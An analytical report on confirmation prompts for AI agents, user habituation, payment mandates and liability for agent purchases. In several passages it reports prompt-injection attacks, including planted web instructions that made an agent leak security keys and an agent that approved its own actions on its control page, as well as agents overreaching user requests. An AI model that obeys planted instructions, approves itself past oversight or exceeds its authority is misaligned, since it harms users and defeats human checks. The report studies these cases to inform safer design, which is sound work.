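*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes how to turn an agent's written instructions into rules that software enforces. Its rules for a medical-records agent block any change until the agent has shown the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has replied CONFIRM. These details help the user catch the wrong patient, but they would not reveal a wrong dose. Other instructions, such as not filling in details the user never specified, require a classifier to interpret the conversation. Fixed rules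 can also be too strict. An earlier rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had authorised them, contrary to the written policy, and the developers had to replace it.

Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Participants wanted to approve payments and other risky steps, but six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a cart. Operator's prompt had ruled out asking for that approval. Adding to a cart is normally a click, so the unnecessary requests probably came from the judge. Two participants thought the number of approvals was about right, and two others preferred more than were strictly necessary.

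Three participants found it excessive to approve a new plan right after they had asked for the change themselves. Four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting. A reject button, like a bare "no" to a telephone booking system, doesn't show which detail is wrong. A button for changing the date or the price limit would let the user correct the action directly.

Some participants felt comfortable leaving the agent to work in the background because they expected it to stop for approval. That confidence is justified only if the guard pauses the agent at the right moments and people read the approval requests. The researchers did not report how often the judge let an irreversible action through or stopped a harmless one. In the task-completion tests, they had the software approve every action automatically.

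The researchers also tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and instructions planted in web pages. None succeeded with the standard safeguards on. When they switched the safeguards off and used GPT-4o, planted instructions made the agent send out private security keys and search email for one-time login codes. Besides the action guard, the safeguards included isolated software containers and a browser without the user's saved logins, so the test doesn't show how much the guard contributed.

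In another of these attacks, the agent logged into its own control page and approved its own actions. An approval step protects the user only if it takes place somewhere the agent can't operate, such as a bank's app on the user's phone.

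## Do people check what they are asked to approve?

Callers to RoomLine corrected 90% of wrong explicit confirmations, but each caller heard only about 30. People who work with agents can see far more, and explicit confirmations protect them only if they keep reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that developers who use Claude Code, a programming agent, have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts.

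### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Researchers have studied it most closely in computer security warnings, which, like confirmation requests, interrupt people and ask for a decision.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance from one showing to the next. People habituated to it substantially less, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked their mouse movements. In a later experiment by several of the same researchers, which lasted a five-day working week, attention partly recovered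 between days but still fell over the week.

Brain activity may fall simply because a familiar picture takes less effort to recognise, so lower activity doesn't prove that someone would miss a danger. Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings* (2020) describes better evidence from a three-week field experiment on warnings about downloading apps. By the end, nearly 80% of people who saw warnings with a changing appearance were still acting safely, compared with 55% of those who saw static ones.

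A security warning often has the same wording every time. A purchase confirmation keeps the same frame while the city, date and price change, so users may stop reading those details. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested a situation closer to the second case. They had people respond to the same dialog box many times, then changed the text in one field and measured who noticed. They also designed "attractors" to draw attention to the most important information. Some were purely visual, while others temporarily blocked the risky choice.

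Everyone in that experiment had seen the dialog many times before the text changed. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues later pointed out in *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It* that the experiment therefore could not measure how habituation affects attention. Measuring that would require comparing them with people who had seen the dialog only a few times.

### What approval rates can and can't show

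Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and argued that many users were approving by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands.

When most requests are safe, even careful users approve most of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are wrong. A user who catches every error approves 98% of the requests, one who catches half approves 99%, and one who never reads them approves 100%. The approval rate therefore barely distinguishes careful users from careless ones.

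Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, and suggests that users examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and some users may reject one just to ask for a change.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue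 rather than growing trust.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than newer users, but also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference in automatic approval may also arise because people who dislike giving an agent this much freedom stop using it before they gain that much experience.

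Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-selected settings. Human supervision helped agents avoid more of these tricks, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and their mental workload rose. Supervisors also have less time to interrupt a purchase than a long programming job, because the purchase may be complete a second after the agent submits it.

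### How many planted errors people catch

To measure attention directly, researchers need to know which requests are wrong. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

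Anthropic published these results while promoting an automatic alternative to permission prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own files. Those who completed 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition. But even early in the session, testers approved more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands, so habituation during the session can't be the whole explanation.

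People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second had a model review them, and a third set standing rules in advance. These rules specified "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

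The group with standing rules let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions, or 60%. The group that approved each action blocked about 20 percentage points more, which implies it blocked roughly 60%. Yan's participants faced only 18 actions, more than a third of them overreaching, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People may look harder when errors are common, but the two studies differed in too many ways to establish this. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved unrequested actions because they liked them.

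A plausible plan can be as hard to judge as a command. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people received plans written by an agent that used GPT-3.5, an older model. Three of the six plans, for exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair, contained flaws that the model itself had produced. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones almost as often as the sound ones. Depending on the task and group, 79–97% trusted each flawed plan and 81–97% trusted each sound one.

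However, a flawed plan did not always lead to a wrong result. Without help from users, the agent repaid the credit card correctly 78% of the time, so trusting that plan was less of a mistake than the scoring implies. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, and the agent never carried out that task correctly unless users could edit the plan. But editing also made the three sound plans worse. They all started at 5 on a five-point quality scale, and after users' edits their averages ranged from 4.3 to 4.7 or 4.8.

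In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to study how they check an agent's finished work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the unresolved cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an "Are you sure?" prompt alone would probably not have helped them.

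Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower checking finds more errors.

Seeing an agent fail may briefly make people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

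### Should agents ask less often?

One argument for fewer approvals is that each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less useful. If there is a 1% chance that a $400 non-refundable ticket is wrong, the cost formula shows that asking about it prevents an expected loss of 68 cents at a catch rate of 17%, but only 20 cents if a long run of trivial prompts has lowered the rate to 5%. Asking is still worth the user's time, valued earlier at 5.6 cents, but the trivial prompts have removed 48 cents of its benefit. A designer who judges each prompt separately will miss this effect. The catch rates come from programming commands, so this example is only an illustration.

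An agent may need approval for only a few of its actions. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, a model reviewed nearly a million tool calls from the company's business customers and other developers and classified 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt the user about eight times in 1,000 actions.

Anthropic has responded by replacing most permission prompts in Claude Code with a classifier, a model that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. In an earlier test, reported in Anthropic's account of building the feature, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's authority. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised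 the action. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, did not authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

Visa also expects approval to become a formality. In June 2026, it announced that its cards would work inside ChatGPT, so that the chatbot could buy things for users. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Visa expects customers to have to approve most of these purchases at first. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, imagined a customer approving a thousand purchases before the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?"

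A thousand approvals are good evidence about the agent only if the customer was checking. If so, and none of the purchases was wrong, the agent's error rate on similar purchases is probably below 0.3%. That is low enough to stop asking about cheap groceries, but not about the $400 ticket, which required an error rate below about 0.03% in the earlier calculation. A record of buying groceries is also weak evidence about buying plane tickets. If the customer had stopped reading after the first fifty purchases, the other 950 approvals would be almost no evidence of the agent's accuracy.

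Many people nevertheless want to be asked, especially about money, as the participants in the Magentic-UI study did. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research from November 2026 that found consumers comfortable with advice from AI but mostly not ready to give an agent control of their money. When Yan let people set their own rules, they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

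People who want to be asked for approval don't necessarily check well. In Yan's group with standing rules, 148 overreaching actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of them. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. Fewer prompts did not make participants more careful, since this group approved more of the overreach than the group that saw every action. A reduction in prompts is therefore not enough evidence for asking less often.

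For many users, the two positions lead to the same design. Someone whose agent mostly searches, reads and drafts can approve every purchase and still see few prompts. The positions conflict for someone whose agent does the household shopping, because nearly every task it completes involves spending.

### What a confirmation should show

Users are more likely to catch an error if the prompt contains the information they need to recognise it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the user knows where the contents came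 from.

One study tested four versions of an approval prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
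| The exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the statistically adjusted estimate ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly at each step, so some of the apparent improvement may come from people becoming more reluctant to approve anything.

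People took twice as long to answer the fullest prompt as the shortest one, and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Each person saw only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would read the fullest prompt after a hundred safe requests.

A prompt should also describe an action's effect in terms the user understands. Of the 290 incident reports about agents and files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counted 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt may show a short command that runs a program but not what the program will do. A travel-booking prompt that read only "submit the form" would be similarly useless.

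Displaying an agent's assumptions may help users check details they never specified. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked people to have an agent compare daily tickets and annual passes for an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. The researchers later tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants recognised 65% of wrong answers when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, compared with 39% when shown a flowchart of its steps. The tasks differed between the designs, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

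The researchers then built the list into a full interface, with green ticks beside the requirements the agent had met, and tested it on 12 new people. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with this interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary display. Their overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. However, they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

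The ticks may have contributed to this false confidence because the interface showed one whenever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was wrong. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their prompts on a separate record of the agent's actions and stating the effect without judging whether it was allowed. Their prototype monitor detected 89% of violations in a separate test. If the monitor misses a violation, the prompt can still leave it out.

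Better content may not be enough to make users check a prompt once it becomes familiar. The experiments with security warnings give designers a reason to vary a confirmation's appearance, or to make the user act on the detail that matters. For a large purchase, for example, the "buy" button might work only after the user selects the travel date. Hossain and colleagues tested neither idea. The extra step would slow down every correct purchase, and users might eventually do it without thinking, so it makes most sense for rare, expensive purchases.

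## What counts as approval of a payment, and can it be given in advance?

When an agent buys something, the user's "yes" also matters to people outside the conversation. The shop wants proof that the order is genuine, and the card issuer wants to know that the cardholder agreed to pay. If the purchase is wrong, someone has to decide who bears the loss. OpenAI's payment product currently asks the user to approve every purchase, but OpenAI and Google expect people to approve some purchases in advance by setting limits for the agent.

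### Buying something with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. It lets dots, OpenAI's personal agents, pay with a user's American Express, Mastercard or Visa card. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describe the steps:

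1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
4. The payment network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number.

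This is a final confirmation that the agent can't skip, since it has nothing to pay with until the user approves. The security check also makes it hard for an agent to approve its own purchase, as one did in the attack on Magentic-UI. But Face ID only establishes who approved the purchase, not whether they read the details, and people who approve many requests often stop reading them.

The review would show a wrong total or an unwanted item, but it would show a non-refundable fare or the wrong San José only if the item's description included the fare conditions or the country.

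An approved purchase can still fail. OpenAI warns that shops' fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases by agents. Some companies also block agents on purpose, and Constantin reports that United Airlines plans to stop agents from booking tickets. The user therefore needs a receipt from the seller to confirm that the purchase went through.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) advertises a security check for every purchase, but the company doesn't intend to keep asking every time. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting that users will be able to delegate purchases over time. According to Constantin, they would do so by setting limits on spending, categories or time periods.

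### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google has published a design for approval in advance, the Agent Payments Protocol. Announced in September 2025, it is an open standard for recording what a user has authorised an agent to buy. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, and says in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer should keep it independent of any one platform.

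The protocol uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop verifies it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the wallet provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor verify it. Either kind can be closed, applying to one finished order, or open, setting conditions for a later order.

When the user is present, the shop first signs the finished order. The agent turns the order into a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the user and asks for a fingerprint or similar check. The surface's software then signs both mandates. Both contain a hash of the order, which is a short code computed from the order's contents. If the order changes, so does the hash. The shop compares the hash with the current order before taking payment, so the agent can't use the approval to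 buy something else. The shop and its payment processor then return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a user can approve a payment in advance and be absent when it is made. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants it to buy, and the user must approve this and pass a security check. The approval is recorded in signed open mandates, which contain the conditions for the order and identify the agent that may use the mandates. When the agent later finds a suitable order, it signs closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The shop and the payment companies check the order against the conditions. If the shop can't tell whether the order meets them, it can bring the user back to approve the finished order.

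| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One finished order and its payment | Conditions for a later order and payment |
| Mandates signed after the user's approval | Closed checkout and payment mandates | Open checkout and payment mandates |
| Mandates signed by the agent | None | Closed checkout and payment mandates |
| What the shop checks | The order matches the signed one | The order matches, and also meets the conditions |

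No language model may run the trusted surface. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. The agent still writes the content of the mandates, but ordinary software displays them and verifies the result. This arrangement has the same advantage as a confirmation generated from the tool call.

### What a mandate can express

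The conditions in version 0.2 cover the permitted shops, items and quantities, the price range, the payment method and the date of payment. For repeated purchases, the user can also set a frequency and a total budget.

These conditions work well for one of the documentation's examples, "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The mandate can specify the exact shoes, a quantity of one and the maximum price. They work less well for another example, in which the user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The mandate can specify the number of tickets and the price, but none of the conditions covers distance from the stage. The agent would need a list of acceptable seats, which may not exist before the tickets go on sale.

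The conditions don't cover refund terms either. In a sample transaction, the user authorises one pair of trainers from one shop for up to $200, and the agent buys them for $199. The order signed by the shop mentions 30-day returns, but the user's mandates don't require them. The agent could have bought the same trainers with no right of return and still met every condition.

Developers can add new types of condition, such as "refundable only". If a shop's software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the check as failed, and it may then ask the user to approve the finished order. This is a sensible default, but detailed mandates won't prevent many interruptions until many shops support the same conditions.

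### What a signature can't prove

The documentation cites the user's signed mandate in answer to a question about mistaken purchases. The signature protects the user if the agent departs from the mandate after the user approves it, but gives much less protection if the agent misunderstood the request before writing the mandate. If the user wants to travel on 13 March and the agent writes 6 March, the user may sign the wrong date, and every later check will then confirm that the purchase matches the mandate.

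"Signed by the user" can also be misleading. In one of the protocol's two trust models, the company that provides the agent holds the signing key and uses it after the user approves on the company's screen. In a dispute about a mistake by the agent, the evidence that the user agreed would come from the company that provides the agent. The documentation says the agent must not have access to the key, but the shop and the bank still have to trust the company to obtain real consent.

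Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, adds in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that a signature can't prove the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. An agent that earned commission from one hotel chain could choose that chain's hotels every time without exceeding a price limit.

The designers of AP2 acknowledge that an agent may choose badly, and rely on the mandate's conditions to limit the loss. Those conditions are useful if the user has authorised one $200 purchase from a known shop, but they give little protection if the limit is $5,000 for a family holiday.

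### Optional mandates in a related protocol

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the wider process of buying through an agent, including how the agent's platform and the shop agree on an order. In the version of 25 August 2026, Google's mandates are an optional extension that applies only if both the shop and the platform support it. Google's documentation recommends the extension for purchases made while the user is absent. The basic protocol is enough if the user is buying directly in Gemini or Google's AI search.

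Google's payment protocol requires a shop to receive a valid checkout mandate as evidence of consent before completing an order. The basic commerce protocol allows the shop to complete an order without a signed mandate from the buyer, so proof of consent depends on the records that the platform and the shop keep.

With the extension, the platform's signature covers the complete order, including the shop's signature. UCP describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. A complete record of the order can show that a shop overcharged, but it can also help the shop defeat a complaint from a buyer who approved something they didn't want.

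The FIDO Alliance is also developing specifications for purchases by agents, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes a related standard from Google and Mastercard, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. EMVCo, the technical body responsible for chip-card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorised, information they don't routinely share now. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) suggests that no single protocol is likely to win, so a user's instructions may have to pass between several.

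### Errors under US contract law

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, some with changes. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an error made while dealing with another person's "electronic agent", if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. Suppose someone types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, and the site places the order without showing it for review. The buyer can cancel the order by notifying the shop promptly after learning of the error, taking reasonable steps to return the goods, and not using or benefiting from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

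The official commentary gives a confirmation screen as one way to let buyers correct mistakes. A shop that shows the buyer the complete order is much less likely to face this defence, so the rule encourages explicit confirmation.

The rule fits badly when the buyer also uses an agent. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as any program that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing what it does, so a language-model agent seems to qualify. But if the buyer's agent books the wrong weekend, the agent made the error in dealing with the airline's software, not the individual. The commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, who is generally responsible for the results. On the most natural reading, section 10 doesn't let the buyer cancel the flight.

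A buyer could argue that the agent belongs to the company that provides it, and that the error was an unclear instruction typed into that company's software. This reading is possible, but the remedy doesn't fit well, because the buyer wants to undo a contract with the airline and the section is written for cases where the seller's own software failed to offer a correction. It's also unclear whether the airline gave "an opportunity" to correct the error if its website showed a review page only to the buyer's agent. With ChatGPT Wallet, the airline could point out that the buyer personally reviewed the purchase.

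Section 14 makes the buyer's position harder by allowing two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. If section 10's special rules don't apply, the result depends on other law, including the ordinary law of mistake. US courts seldom release one party from a contract because of that party's own mistake, unless the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A buyer would have a better case against an airline that wrongly listed a fare as refundable than against one that sold the flight the agent ordered.

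Card law has a separate test for whether a charge was authorised. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Aashis Luitel, Fortune, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The US Truth in Lending Act limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. The user gave no actual authority to buy the shirt. But the shop might argue that an agent with access to the user's account and saved card had apparent authority, and a user who kept the shirt would have benefited. The Act was also written for card use by people, so it isn't certain how it applies to software.

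ChatGPT Wallet would probably prevent the shirt purchase, since the user would have to approve it with a face or fingerprint scan. It protects the user less when they want to buy something but the agent prepares the wrong purchase.

### The EU's order button

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011) is stricter, requiring consumers to explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay when they place an order online. If the website uses a button, its label must be "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Directly before the order, the trader must also show the main characteristics of the goods or service and the total price. A consumer isn't bound by the order if the trader fails to obtain the acknowledgement or uses an inadequate label.

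The EU's Court of Justice has applied this rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a traveller booked hotel rooms with a button labelled "complete booking". The court held that whether the label is clear enough depends only on the words on the button, not on the rest of the page. In *Conny* (2024), tenants used a website to recover excess rent and would owe a fee only if the claim succeeded. The court held that the rule still applied.

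Neither case involved an agent pressing the button. A trader could argue that it labelled the button correctly and the agent pressed it on the consumer's behalf. The consumer could answer that the directive requires the consumer's own acknowledgement, and that the label doesn't warn anyone if only software reads it. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the directive's wording doesn't settle which is right.

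If the user approves the finished order on a separate screen, that screen could carry the required wording, no matter who then presses the shop's button. Approval in advance is harder to fit to the rule. *Conny* suggests that a trader needs the acknowledgement even when payment is conditional. A user who authorises "two tickets for up to $1,000" hasn't seen the final price or the exact seats, and may not know who the seller will be. The trader would therefore struggle to show that it gave this information directly before the consumer placed the order.

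The directive also gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases without giving a reason, so they could usually return an unwanted shirt. The right doesn't cover airline tickets or hotel rooms booked for specific dates, where a mistake is likely to cost much more.

### Authentication tied to an amount and a payee

EU payment law treats consent and authentication separately. Under the second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, but the payer can consent to a series of payments in advance. A general rule against advance approval would therefore be wrong.

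To authenticate most online payments that the payer initiates, the bank must check at least two of three things: something the payer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. Under the detailed rules, the payer must be aware of both, and changing either invalidates the authentication code.

A user who sees "$412 to this airline" on a phone and approves it with a fingerprint could meet these requirements. So could a closed payment mandate, if the bank's authentication covers the amount and payee it contains. An open mandate for "up to $500, from any of these four airlines" has no specific amount and may not have a single payee. The agent later signs a mandate that has both, but its signature doesn't verify something the absent user knows, has or is.

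Banks may skip strong authentication for payments of up to €30, within a limit on either the number or the total value of such payments between checks. They may also skip it for payments to a shop that the payer has put on a list of trusted payees. These exceptions suit an agent that buys groceries from a regular shop better than one that searches the whole web for a flight.

Another possibility is a payment initiated by the seller under a standing agreement, where the payer usually needs strong authentication only when setting up the agreement remotely. To compensate, the directive gives the payer eight weeks to claim a refund if the original authorisation didn't state an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. It's unclear whether a purchase started by the user's own agent would count as initiated by the seller. Even if it did, the refund right covers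 only unexpectedly high charges, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent paid a normal price for the wrong flight.

### A holiday that was authorised, delivered and wrong

Wagman argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster way to check out, and that users should approve the instruction instead. But she thinks this will work only if mandates capture what the user is trying to achieve and the parties know in advance who will pay for mistakes.

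Her example is a family holiday with a budget of $5,000. The family's agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counter-offer in which the airline's agent has quietly removed the checked bags. The family's agent has authority to make every payment, and every seller delivers what that agent ordered.

| What went wrong | If the user approves each booking | With the conditions in Google's version 0.2 | With a mandate that captures intent |
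|---|---|---|---|
| Flights on the wrong weekend | Visible if the screen shows the dates | Not caught by the date condition, which concerns the date of payment | Caught if the mandate has the right travel dates |
| Non-refundable fare | Visible if the screen shows the fare terms | Not caught | Caught by a rule to ask before buying anything non-refundable |
| Hotel far from the beach | Easy to miss unless the screen gives the distance | Not caught unless the user listed acceptable hotels | Caught if the mandate sets a maximum distance and someone can verify it |
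| No checked bags | Easy to miss unless the screen lists what the fare includes | Caught only if the mandate requires the bags as separate items | Caught if the mandate requires bags |

A spending limit catches none of these mistakes, which supports Wagman's case for richer mandates. However, the last column applies only if the agent has translated the user's wishes correctly, turning "near the beach" into a distance and "the second weekend in June" into dates. The user still has to check that translation before seeing any actual flights or hotels.

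The example also weakens her argument against approving every purchase, because a holiday involves only a few large bookings. Checking three bookings for a minute each would take $1 of the user's time at $20 an hour. If there is a 5% chance of a $1,000 mistake and the user catches half of such mistakes, the checks would save $25 on average. These numbers are illustrative, but the checks would be worthwhile even if users caught only one mistake in 20. A clear approval screen for the flights and the hotel is the better answer for the family in her example.

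The case for approving a payment in advance is stronger when the chance to buy is brief or unpredictable. Someone who wants concert tickets may be asleep when they go on sale, and the tickets could sell out while the agent waits for an answer. Advance approval also makes sense for small, frequent purchases from a known shop, where the loss from each mistake is low.

### Who should pay for the agent's mistake?

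Wagman lists five parties who might bear the loss: the user who gave an unclear instruction, the company whose model misread it, the seller whose agent obtained worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider. She writes that no rule currently determines which of them does.

There is no rule made for agents, so existing law applies, and it leaves most of the risk with the user. If the contract with the airline is valid and the user authorised the payment, the user normally has to pay. Card disputes may help if a seller delivers something defective or different from what the agent ordered, but the airline here delivered the flight the agent booked. The user would then have to recover the money from the company that provided the agent, whose terms of service could limit its liability.

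Wagman suggests asking which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the booking on the wrong weekend, that would often be the agent's provider, which can test how its model handles dates and show the dates clearly before payment. It would be the user if the user typed the wrong date. For the bags missing from the booking, it might be the airline, which could state plainly that its new offer no longer includes them.

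Her precedent is the liability change that accompanied chip cards, which made the party that hadn't adopted chip technology responsible for certain counterfeit-fraud losses. That gave shops and banks a reason to upgrade. But it's much harder to establish whether an agent reasonably interpreted "a relaxing hotel near the beach" than whether a shop had a chip reader. A liability rule for agents would be easier to apply to specific failures, such as buying outside the stated dates or hiding a non-refundable fare.

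Payment companies and AI developers may not settle by themselves who bears the loss, since, as Wagman observes, each party writing the standards would prefer that someone else bear it. Google's protocol is meant to supply evidence, but card networks still decide who is responsible. Wagman also proposes a duty of loyalty for agents, modelled on the rules for financial advisers, because a platform that earns money from sellers has a conflict of interest that users can't see. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now.

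Better records would make any liability rule easier to apply. Luitel points out that even if the shop, the agent's provider and the payment service each keep accurate records, those records may not link the charge to the user's original request. He proposes that the provider save the request, turn it into limits that other systems can enforce, and show the user those limits before the agent starts. Each company would then check the agent's authority before acting. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions and would direct the government's standards institute to work on verifying delegated authority. According to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require records that connect the whole transaction across companies.

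If the original request were on file, an arbiter could see that the family asked for 13 June and the agent wrote 20 June in the mandate. The provider might argue that the family accepted the change by signing, but most participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans, so a signature on a plausible mandate is weak evidence that someone noticed the wrong date. Providers would also have less reason to make such errors easy to see if signing always made the user bear the loss.
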